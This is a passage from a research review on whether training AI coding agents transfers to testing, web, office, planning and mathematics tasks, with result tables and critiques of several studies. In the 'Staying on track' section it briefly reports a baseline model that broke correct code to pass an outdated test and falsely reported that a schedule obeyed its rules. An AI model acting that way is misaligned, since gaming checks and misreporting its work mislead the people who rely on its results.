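Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *HYBRID-GYM* that agents trained only on fixing issues do not transfer reliably to other coding tasks. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on several datasets using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates successful trajectories from a stronger model. Three of the datasets contain only issue fixing. One comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another from *R2E-Gym* (2025), and the largest is SWE-smith.

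Besides SWE-bench Verified, the researchers used two benchmarks of other work. SWT-Bench asks the agent to write a test that reproduces a reported bug, and Commit-0 asks it to build a library of code. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Trajectories | Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
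|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 31.2% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Training on R2E-Gym multiplied the model's score for fixing issues on SWE-bench Verified by almost five but halved its score for writing tests. Still, all three issue-fixing training sets brought some gain in building libraries, and SWE-smith also slightly improved test writing. This may be partly because SWE-smith draws on 128 repositories, compared with 10 or 11 for the other two.

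Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) introduced SWE-Playground slightly earlier, in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*. They had language models invent 28 software projects, break them into tasks and write the tests. The resulting trajectories cover fixing issues, reproducing them with tests, and building software from scratch. They also found that models trained only on fixing issues did poorly at writing tests, and concluded that such training overfits to a narrow range of tasks.

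The two studies are not fully independent. They share an author, Graham Neubig, and report identical scores for the issue-fixing models on the smaller version of SWT-Bench. Xie and colleagues also tested on the larger version shown in the table, where training on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym again made the model worse.

### Hybrid-Gym's practice tasks

To find out what different coding tasks have in common, Xie and colleagues took 200 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each task and had another model sort every action into one of five components.

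| Component | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and reasoning | 6.0% | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| Exploring the repository | 49.1% | 40.3% | 27.3% |
| Running existing code | 4.7% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Writing the solution | 12.7% | 16.2% | 53.8% |
| Checking the solution | 27.6% | 25.9% | 10.9% |

The profiles for fixing issues and writing tests are similar, but building libraries involves far more writing and much less checking. The researchers nevertheless describe all three as similar. Planning has no row of its own because an agent can plan while doing any of these things. The jobs mostly share exploration, meaning searches for the right file or function. Such searches matter a great deal in a codebase but hardly at all in a kettle launch.

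From this analysis they designed four practice tasks that train the shared components without anyone having to install a whole repository and get it running:

- Function localisation gives the agent a description of a function, and the agent must find it and write its documentation.
- Issue localisation gives it a bug report, and it must find the relevant code and leave a comment with a plan for the fix.
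- Dependency search asks it to find and label every piece of code in the repository that a given function calls directly.
- Function generation asks it to write the missing body of a function.

None of the four tasks involves fixing an issue from start to finish, yet training on all of them raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 32.4% and improved its results on the other two benchmarks. Training on a single task could also be effective. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on 500 examples of function localisation raised the SWE-bench score from 1.8% to 12.8%, while training on SWE-Gym's 491 examples of actual issue fixing raised it to 10.6%.

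This comparison may overstate the benefit of the practice tasks, because the training sets used different teacher models. R2E-Gym's trajectories came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Hybrid-Gym's came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a large Qwen model. Xie and colleagues found that trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made the student worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns and the student learned to reason without calling any tools. Putting both in the same turn fixed the problem.

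Further experiments tested transfer on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks. Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent described its plan in a message without editing a file. Training on short programming exercises didn't help much, even when the researchers wrapped them in a dummy repository. Longer trajectories helped more than the same number of short ones, and 500 examples from 500 repositories helped more than 500 examples from 7. Training on the repositories that SWE-bench uses gave no extra advantage, which suggests that the model was learning how to work in a repository more than facts about particular ones.

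If practice at locating code helps with fixing it only when both tasks end in an edited file, there is less reason to expect far transfer from coding to work that produces a budget or a supplier agreement. However, the models tested were fairly weak, and stronger ones may depend less on the tasks having the same kind of output.

### Why the results differ

The models started at very different levels. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got stuck repeating the same action in nearly 30% of its SWE-bench runs. Training on Hybrid-Gym cut this to about 2%, so part of what the model learned was how to operate as an agent. Kimi K2.7 Code could already do that, and its remaining weakness was finishing tasks. Improvements at such different stages may not transfer in the same way.

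The training methods differ too. Imitation teaches a model to copy everything in an example, including habits that suit only one type of task. Reinforcement learning with a varied set of tasks favours whatever raises the reward across all of them, and an agent that stopped calling tools, as the student of o3-mini did, would earn nothing. But the method can't be the whole explanation, because Hybrid-Gym achieved its transfer by imitation alone. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that conditions varied widely across the experiments behind the idea that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises.

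Other experiments with reinforcement learning tend to find near transfer. *Tmax* (2026) trained agents on 13,565 terminal environments and found gains on SWE-bench Verified as well. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained a model to repair one-line faults in single files, and its success rate on whole repositories rose from 25.9% to 32.7%. Rewarding only passed tests raised it to 28.1%, so the larger gain depended on a reward that also favoured precise edits. Hybrid-Gym found no transfer from short exercises, so this result suggests that the reward can matter as much as the size of the practice task.

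Variety in the training tasks probably matters as well. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig trained a small model on 213 issue-fixing trajectories, and it scored 11.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding 280 trajectories of general development work left the score unchanged. Adding another 211, in which the agent reproduced bugs or built libraries, raised it to 17.0%. Quantity alone doesn't explain the gain, since the larger addition had no effect. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Coding Agents via Atomic Skills*, argue for training models on component skills such as locating code, editing and writing tests, not only on complete benchmark tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a similar mixture raised the SWE-bench Verified score only from 48.9% to 49.9%, a gain small enough to be chance.

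*One to More, More to One* (2026) warns that training on several categories of repository work together can improve one category and harm another while the overall score hides the damage. Surge's training set covered varied subjects and included both repository and terminal tasks, but its benchmarks would not reveal damage to skills they don't test. *SWE Atlas* has 90 test-writing tasks, 124 questions about codebases and 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code. Until someone tests both versions of the Kimi model on work like this, no one can rule out that its gains at building software came with a loss like the R2E-Gym model's.

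## Experiments that train on coding and test outside software

The direct way to look for far transfer is to train one copy of a model on coding, leave a second unchanged, and test both on tasks unrelated to software. A third copy should get the same amount of training on something else, because almost any extra training might help. Experiments this complete are rare, but DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one that comes close.

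### Code and search practice against general agent tasks

DeepSeek wanted to know whether training on invented agent tasks would improve a model's performance on more realistic ones. To create each task, an agent filled a small database and wrote tools for querying it. It then wrote the task, along with one program to solve it and another to check the answer. It made the task harder in stages, adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

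One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second day's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4, and the afternoon's attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. Cheaper hotels come with looser limits. The task resembles the kettle launch much more than the username bug does, because a choice in one part of the plan changes what is allowed in the others. But a program can check an itinerary instantly, and hotel prices in the database never change.

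DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and gave it reinforcement learning on the invented tasks alone. The comparison model was V3.2-Exp, an earlier release whose reinforcement learning on agent tasks had covered only code and search. The tests were τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. In the last two, agents operate real applications through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

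Training on the invented tasks substantially improved performance on all three benchmarks, while training on code and search brought no substantial improvement on any of them. The report shows the sizes of the gains only in a graph.

The comparison is imperfect because V3.2-Exp is a separate product, not a matched training run. Its reinforcement learning also included reasoning problems and training on human preferences, whereas the other model was trained only on the invented tasks. DeepSeek also trained that other model to act without reasoning in writing first, to exclude the effects of longer reasoning. Written reasoning can make a large difference. In the finished V3.2, it raised the MCP-Mark score from 26.5% to 38.0%.

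The two models may also have started from different points. DeepSeek compared both with the fine-tuned version of V3.2. If V3.2-Exp started from a weaker version, reinforcement learning could have improved it without raising it above this baseline. V3.2's fine-tuning data came partly from specialist models, including one for general agent tasks, so the baseline may already have been trained on tasks like those in the tests.

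The comparison also does not separate the effects of code and search, so one might have helped while the other did harm. The invented tasks had an obvious advantage because, like the tests, they required the model to call unfamiliar tools with exact arguments. Although the tests used tools and environments that were not part of its reinforcement learning, the improvement is still closer to near than to far transfer.

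These flaws could hide a modest benefit from coding practice but are less likely to hide a large one. If coding practice improved agent work of every kind, as the general-agent hypothesis predicts, V3.2-Exp should have scored above the baseline on at least one of the three benchmarks.

DeepSeek also noticed that the finished V3.2 often rechecks work it has already verified. On some tasks, particularly those in MCP-Mark that involve GitHub or a web browser, the repeated checks made the trajectory too long for the model's context window, which lowered the score. DeepSeek doesn't trace this habit to coding practice, but the result shows that thorough checking, which Mehta and colleagues found very useful in programming, can lower scores on other tasks.

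### Bug-fixing practice and work on the web

In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on software alone, using reinforcement learning on about 4,500 bug-fixing tasks from R2E-Gym, without any example solutions from a stronger model. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%.

They then tested the model on two benchmarks outside software. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions that require repeated searches of a fixed collection of documents. WebArena has 812 tasks on working websites, such as shops and discussion forums, where the agent must complete a sequence of steps in a browser.

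| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 39.4% | 15.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 13.75% | 16.25% | 2.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 18.1% | 19.4% | 1.3 |
| WebArena | 15.8% | 17.0% | 1.2 |

Cao and colleagues describe this as effective generalisation, but the gains outside software are less than a tenth of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. They could also be due to chance. If the runs before and after training are independent, the difference on each of the two web benchmarks has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Even the Terminal-Bench gain amounts to 2 more tasks out of 80.

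Training changed the model's behaviour more clearly than its scores. Its average attempt at a bug grew from 18 turns to 25 during training, and it searched the code more often. On BrowseComp-Plus, which it had not trained on, it also took more turns per question, 4.6 instead of 3.7. The habit of looking further before answering seems to have carried over, but it led to few extra correct answers.

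The tests may have been too short to show the benefit. When Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the trained model had little or no advantage in the early steps of a task but chose better actions later. If bug-fixing practice mainly improves the later stages of long tasks, a benchmark that takes fewer than five turns per question might not show that improvement. A kettle launch, with weeks of messages and revisions, could show more of it. However, Zhu and colleagues tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on, so they don't show that late-stage improvement carries over to other work.

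Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning and found no decline on any of their outside benchmarks. They didn't measure how well their model wrote tests, though, and imitating bug-fixing trajectories from the same R2E-Gym collection had halved another model's score for that skill.

### Learning to recover from failed attempts

In a more recent paper, *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains when they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recover from its own failures on terminal tasks.

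The researchers let the model attempt a task and, when it failed, saved the state of the computer. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from the saved state. The researchers told it that the attempt had failed, but not which tests had failed. They also gave it a written procedure: inspect what the failed attempt left behind, work out again what the task requires, find the cause of the failure, and decide what to keep and what to discard. The same procedure could be used outside software, for example by a manager whose factory has missed a delivery.

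Of about 10,000 successful recoveries, the researchers used 6,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 as tasks for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the small model made 16 attempts at each task. The training software saved one of the failures and later had the model make 16 attempts to recover from it, so the model learned from its own recent mistakes.

The model's score rose from 20.2% to 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 37.8% to 48.8% on SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of realistic spreadsheet tasks. Its score on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 76.7% to 86.7% on the 2024 problems and from 73.3% to 93.3% on the 2025 problems.

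The spreadsheet result is probably the most encouraging in this group of studies, because office workers do such jobs all the time. But the benchmark is closer to coding than it looks. Xie, Feng and colleagues gave the agent a command line, so it presumably edited the spreadsheets by writing commands and short programs, much as it had in training. The agent would have no comparable tool for a task such as persuading a printer to wait for the safety mark.

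The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain is 6 problems. Chang and colleagues, who developed Amazon's Rufus-Air model, found that repeated runs of one unchanged model on the 2025 problems differed by 4.6 points, even after averaging eight attempts at each problem. Luck alone is still unlikely to explain ReTerm's results, since the model solved 45 of the 60 problems from the two years' exams before training and 54 after.

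But recovery from failed commands is an unlikely explanation too, because the mathematics required no commands. The model may have learned better reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's examples. It may also have learned to finish its answers within the length limit, which Yang found to be one source of improvement in other trained models.

The researchers tested two other versions of the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One that had only imitated the stronger model scored 25.8%, and one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 28.0%. But they report spreadsheet and mathematics scores only for the original model and the fully trained one, so the experiment can't show whether the gains outside software came from practice at terminal tasks, the stronger model's example, or the focus on recovery.

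Xie, Feng and colleagues also looked at planning errors, which few studies do. They had another model sort the agents' mistakes on Terminal-Bench into errors in planning, using tools, carrying out the work, checking it and managing time, and then checked its judgements by hand. Planning errors meant misunderstanding the requirements or choosing the wrong strategy. The trained model recovered from all five kinds of mistake more often than the original did, but its recovery rate was above 32% only for mistakes in using tools. This is evidence of better replanning in technical work, though the researchers did not repeat the analysis on the spreadsheet jobs.

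### Tests that need only one answer

Some researchers have tested coding-trained models on questions that need no tools and only one answer. These tests can show whether coding practice improves reasoning in general, but not whether an agent keeps track of its commitments or changes its plan when something goes wrong.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) is the best known of these experiments. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug reports and fixes from public repositories. The model received a report and the full text of the relevant files, then reasoned in writing and gave its edits in a single response. The training software never ran the edited program. It gave a reward of −1 if the response had the wrong format, and otherwise a reward from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the model's patch matched the repository's own fix. A correct fix written differently could therefore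 get a low reward, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

They also trained a second copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning. The training data included the same bug fixes, with reasoning generated by the original Llama model, and general coding and conversation data to preserve the copy's other skills. They then tested both copies on tasks that differed from the bug-fixing task.

| Test | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
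|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, first version) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, second version) | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Working out a program's input (CRUXEval-I) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Working out a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict marking (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
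| Mathematics, lenient marking (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on software taught the model general reasoning skills, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse on average. The mathematics scores weaken both conclusions. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 10.5 points under strict marking, which accepts answers only in the requested format, but by 2.8 points under lenient marking, which also accepts another common format. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from following the format better.

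Whether supervised fine-tuning did any harm overall also depends on the marking. If the five subjects in the table count equally, the fine-tuned copy lost an average of 1.3 points under strict marking but gained 0.7 under lenient marking. Reinforcement learning still did better, with an average gain of 3.8 points under lenient marking. Most of that gain came from working out what programs do, which is a coding skill. The gain in general knowledge was only 0.3 points.

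Wei and colleagues also give examples of the trained model reconsidering its assumptions, comparing several approaches, and splitting a mathematics problem into smaller parts. Splitting up a problem is part of planning. The examples show that the model sometimes split problems up after training, but not how much more often it did so than before.

Coding practice may also make a model worse at some questions. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air in stages, one of which was reinforcement learning on 29,405 programming problems, many from contests. This stage raised the model's LiveCodeBench score by 7.3 points. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 73.5% to 67.9%, though part of the drop could reflect a difference in testing, because the two figures come from the evaluations of different stages. Its score on the 2025 AIME problems barely changed, from 88.0%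 to 87.6%. The next stage trained the model to follow instructions and brought the GPQA score back up to 71.1%, so any harm was at least partly reversible.

### Coding as one part of a training mixture

Developers rarely train a model on coding alone. They combine it with mathematics, conversation, search and other agent tasks, so a practical test is to add or remove the coding tasks and measure how performance on the other tasks changes.

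In *Beyond Quantity* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents on more varied trajectories, researchers removed the tool for running code and left the agent with ordinary tool calls. Its scores on four coding tests fell by 0.5 to 4.8 points. Its scores on general tool use rose slightly, from 36.7% to 37.6% on BFCL, which tests whether models call functions correctly, and from 56.1% to 56.7% on a customer-service benchmark. The researchers suggest that an agent with fewer kinds of action is less likely to overthink. The increases are too small to show that the code tool harmed general tool use, but there is no sign that it helped.

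Rufus-Air was trained in separate stages for general agent work, coding-agent work and search, but Chang and colleagues' stage-by-stage summary doesn't isolate the effect of the coding-agent stage on tasks outside software. It gives scores from immediately before and after that stage only for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. On the retail part of τ²-bench, the model scored 83.8% before the stage and 85.3% when finished, by which time it had also practised search and been trained on human preferences. The small rise suggests that the coding-agent stage did no lasting damage to the model's customer-service performance, but it can't show that the stage helped.

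*Agent Data Protocol* (2025) tests whether training on varied agent data improves coding. Qwen3-8B solved 11.0% of the SWE-bench tasks after training on SWE-smith coding data alone, and 16.6% after training on a mixture of data from many kinds of agent work. For the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 1.0% and 10.4%. Varied data seems to improve coding, although the size and quality of the two collections could also account for some of the difference. Mehta and colleagues likewise found gains on coding benchmarks after training a model on office work.

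Results like these make it harder to credit coding practice for a model's general improvement. If varied training raises coding scores, a model with a high SWE-bench score may plan well because of its other training, as the common-cause hypothesis predicts.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to answering this question directly in a Salesforce study, *MCP-Universe RL*. They trained separate agents from the same starting model, gpt-oss-20b, with the same algorithm and nearly the same settings. One agent fixed bugs, one answered difficult questions by searching the web, and one used everyday applications, for example to place orders or move money between accounts. They did not test every agent on all three kinds of task, which would have shown how much of each skill carries over to the others.

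However, Luo and colleagues built the system to make training easier, and they report only how each agent did in its own field. Success rates rose from about 11% to 43% for the bug-fixing agent, from 22% to 52% for the web research agent, and from 48% to 55% for the agent that uses applications. These figures come from the training tasks, so they don't measure even near transfer.

All three agents learned to work for longer. Average response length more than doubled for the bug-fixing agent, grew fivefold for the application user, and grew more than tenfold for the web researcher. Agents may therefore learn persistence from any sort of practice. The experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that persistence alone helps little, since their bug-fixing model also searched for longer on BrowseComp-Plus but gained only 1.3 points.

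### How few of the tests involve planning

The table shows how training on coding or using a code tool affected models' results on tests outside software. Positive numbers mean the model did better with the training or tool than without it.

| Study | Coding practice | Test outside software | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Code and search tasks | τ²-bench, MCP-Mark, MCP-Universe | No improvement |
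| Cao and colleagues | Bug fixing | BrowseComp-Plus | +1.3 |
| | | WebArena | +1.2 |
| Xie, Feng and colleagues | Terminal tasks, with examples from a stronger model | SpreadsheetBench Verified | +11.0 |
| | | AIME 2024 | +10.0 |
| | | AIME 2025 | +20.0 |
| Wei and colleagues | Bug fixing in a single response | MATH, lenient marking | +2.8 |
| | | MMLU | +0.3 |
| Chang and colleagues | Programming problems | GPQA | −5.6 |
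| | | AIME 2025 | −0.4 |
| *Beyond Quantity* | Agent training with a code tool | BFCL | −0.9 |
| | | Customer service | −0.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | Bug fixing | None reported | – |

Only four of the seven studies include multi-step tasks outside software: *DeepSeek-V3.2*, *Beyond Quantity*, and those by Cao and colleagues and by Xie, Feng and colleagues. The large gains in the table all come from one study, whose training also included examples from a stronger model. Even on the multi-step tasks, a higher score could come from calling tools more accurately or stopping early less often rather than from better planning.

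DeepSeek's invented tasks come closest to a test of planning, because arranging a trip within interlocking limits on hotels, meals and tickets is mostly a planning problem. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, V3.2-Exp solved 12% at the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. V3.2-Exp was therefore still poor at these tasks after its training on code and search. Its score before that training is missing, so nobody can tell whether the coding practice helped.

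## Experiments that train on other domains

If training on non-coding tasks makes a model better at coding, the two kinds of work must share something that training can improve, as the general-agent hypothesis requires. But such experiments can't show that coding practice improves other work, because transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one text environment at a time and tested them in others. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score on an online shopping task from 28.6% to 47.1%, but training it on the shopping task raised its score on the search questions only from 31.2% to 33.3%.

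### Office work that improved coding

The most encouraging result comes from Surge AI, the company behind the coding experiment with 1,700 tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and planning, none of which was a software-engineering task. One example they describe is a review of a company's software subscriptions. The agent has to find the contracts, compare each tool's cost with its use, and notice that one contract renews automatically next week. This review resembles the kettle launch much more than the username bug does.

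The original model rarely finished such tasks, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reward. The researchers therefore first used supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each task eight times and the reward for each attempt was the share of the grader's criteria it met.

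A companion paper on the same experiment, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), adds that attempts meeting fewer than half of the criteria received a minimum reward for effort. This minimum was the sum of 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An attempt that met one criterion in ten could therefore score 0.40 instead of 0.10.

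| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 unused office tasks | Same as training | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calling | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

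Scores fell slightly on two parts of BFCL-V4, Non-Live and Hallucination. Mehta and colleagues did only one training run and give no confidence intervals, but we can use the number of tasks to roughly check whether the gains are luck. If the runs before and after training are independent, the difference between their scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 5.8-point gain is unlikely to be luck. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, which makes the standard error about 7.5 points, so the gain there could easily be luck.

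### Staying on track

Ritchie and colleagues argue that the model became better at "goal-directed execution", which means keeping track of its goals and situation across many nested subtasks. They divide this into four abilities: choosing the right immediate goal, gathering and combining the relevant facts, remembering the overall requirements, and checking the result. These cover most of multi-step planning in the broad sense.

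In one example, the agent had to build a course schedule using only second-year courses. The original model noted the rule and ruled out a first-year statistics course, but later added that course while fixing an overloaded semester and reported that the schedule obeyed the rule. The trained model kept to the rule and moved another course instead. A coding task showed a similar change. The original model wrote a parser that correctly kept certain line endings, then broke it to pass an outdated test that required the old behaviour. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date.

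Statistics from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks support part of this account. The model ran a formal test in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%, although its training did not reward running software tests. The share of retrieved text that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and its average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. There is no such statistic for holding on to requirements, so the evidence for that ability comes only from examples.

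Those examples all come from tasks that the model newly solved. Ritchie and colleagues list 77 on SWE-Bench Pro, but the scores imply a net gain of only about 42, so the trained model probably failed about 35 tasks that the original had solved. They did not analyse these failures. Their counts may also mix different runs, since they list 12 newly solved tasks among the unused office tasks, but the score of 27.5% on those tasks means only 11 successes in total.

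The office tasks were also closer to coding than their subject matter suggests. Mehta and colleagues included terminals among the agent's tools and saved large tool outputs to files that it could search with grep, which coding agents use constantly. Some of the coding gain may come from practice with these tools, or from imitating Kimi K2.6's way of working. The researchers did not test the two training stages separately or train a comparison model on an equal amount of coding. They also acknowledge that greater persistence or better instruction-following could explain part of the gain. The training environment reused some of Toolathlon's tools, which makes that benchmark a weaker test of transfer.

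Surge AI compares the model to a junior engineer who takes a year off to plan weddings and comes back better at reviewing code. The kettle launch would require transfer in the opposite direction, from programming to planning.

### Practice that made other skills worse

Liu and colleagues at Meta obtained much less encouraging results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, in WebShop it looks for a product that matches a request, and in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments. The fourth environment, Sokoban, is a puzzle in which the agent must push a box to a target, and a careless push can make this impossible.

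The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting checkpoints. The first had a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second then had supervised fine-tuning on expert SciWorld trajectories, mixed with the first checkpoint's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the success rates from the second checkpoint, averaged over the later part of training and three repetitions:

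| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every model improved greatly at the task it was trained on, and all 12 scores on untrained tasks fell. Measured from the first checkpoint, four of the six scores on untrained tasks fell and the other two rose by less than 2 points.

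The Sokoban result is the most relevant to planning because the puzzle requires almost no factual knowledge, and the agent has to think several moves ahead because some mistakes are permanent. The model more than tripled its success rate at Sokoban but became slightly worse at chores, shopping and laboratory work. At least in a model of this size, practising planning in one setting did not produce a general planning skill.

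### Which environments do less damage

The size of the losses varied with the training environment. Liu and colleagues ranked the four environments by how well the model trained on each one did on the other tasks. From best to worst, the order was SciWorld, Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Two other properties of the environments fitted this order better than realism, which did not explain why training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage than training on ALFWorld's realistic household chores.

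The researchers measured two properties of the environments, state richness and planning complexity. State richness is the amount of information that the agent must read at each step, which they measured in characters. An average observation had 3,114 characters in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. Sokoban averaged 44.0 steps and WebShop 33.9.

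This measure of planning complexity is doubtful because it may reflect little more than difficulty. Each failure counts as 50 steps, so any environment where the model usually fails will look complex, whatever the reason for the failures. Ranking the four environments by the starting model's failure rate gives the same order.

The evidence for state richness is better because the researchers tested it directly. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, without changing the goals or rewards. This raised the combined score on untrained tasks in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% in relative terms. However, it mostly reduced the losses, as only one of the 15 scores on untrained tasks ended up above its starting level.

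Coding practice looks fairly good by these standards, since repositories are large and the tasks are long.

The preparation before reinforcement learning also mattered. Training on Sokoban cut the first checkpoint's WebShop score by 56% but the second's by only 11%. Training on WebShop left the first checkpoint's Sokoban score almost unchanged but cut the second's by 36%. The second checkpoint's fine-tuning had included WebShop but not Sokoban, which seems to have made its WebShop skill harder to lose and its Sokoban skill easier to lose. This preparation resembles mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers add knowledge of chosen fields.

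Written reasoning helped to preserve other skills too. When the researchers trained the second checkpoint on ALFWorld without letting it reason before acting, its WebShop score fell to 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it could reason. The model trained from the first checkpoint without reasoning scored slightly higher on ALFWorld itself, 77% against 73% with reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had learned shortcuts that worked only there. Some Sokoban scores, however, were higher without reasoning.

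### Mathematics and on-policy training

Programs can check answers in mathematics as well as in coding, so developers have trained models heavily on both. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, and concluded that most models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains.

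To measure how far gains in mathematics carried over to other skills, the researchers divided a model's average relative gain in another group of tests by its average relative gain in mathematics, and multiplied by 100. A model that improved by 50% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere would score 20, and a negative score means that the other skills got worse. Most negative scores were on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. On other reasoning tasks, nearly all the models had positive scores.

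One of those reasoning tests was ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about actions and their effects in standard planning problems. Of the seven models that started from versions already able to follow instructions, five improved on ACPBench by 2 to 11 points, one stayed the same, and one fell by 21 points. All seven were trained by supervised fine-tuning, but on different data, so the results can't show which training material helped. ACPBench also tests reasoning about plans without requiring the model to carry one out.

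Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems.

| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
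| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. The very large gains on ACPBench are less informative. The original model scored 10.7 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, so it was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form.

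The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it has just written. Reinforcement learning normally works this way. Imitating another model is off-policy, because the model must learn to produce text it might never have written. According to the paper, on-policy training transfers better whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning.

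On-policy training also changes the model less. Researchers measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p ln(p / q),

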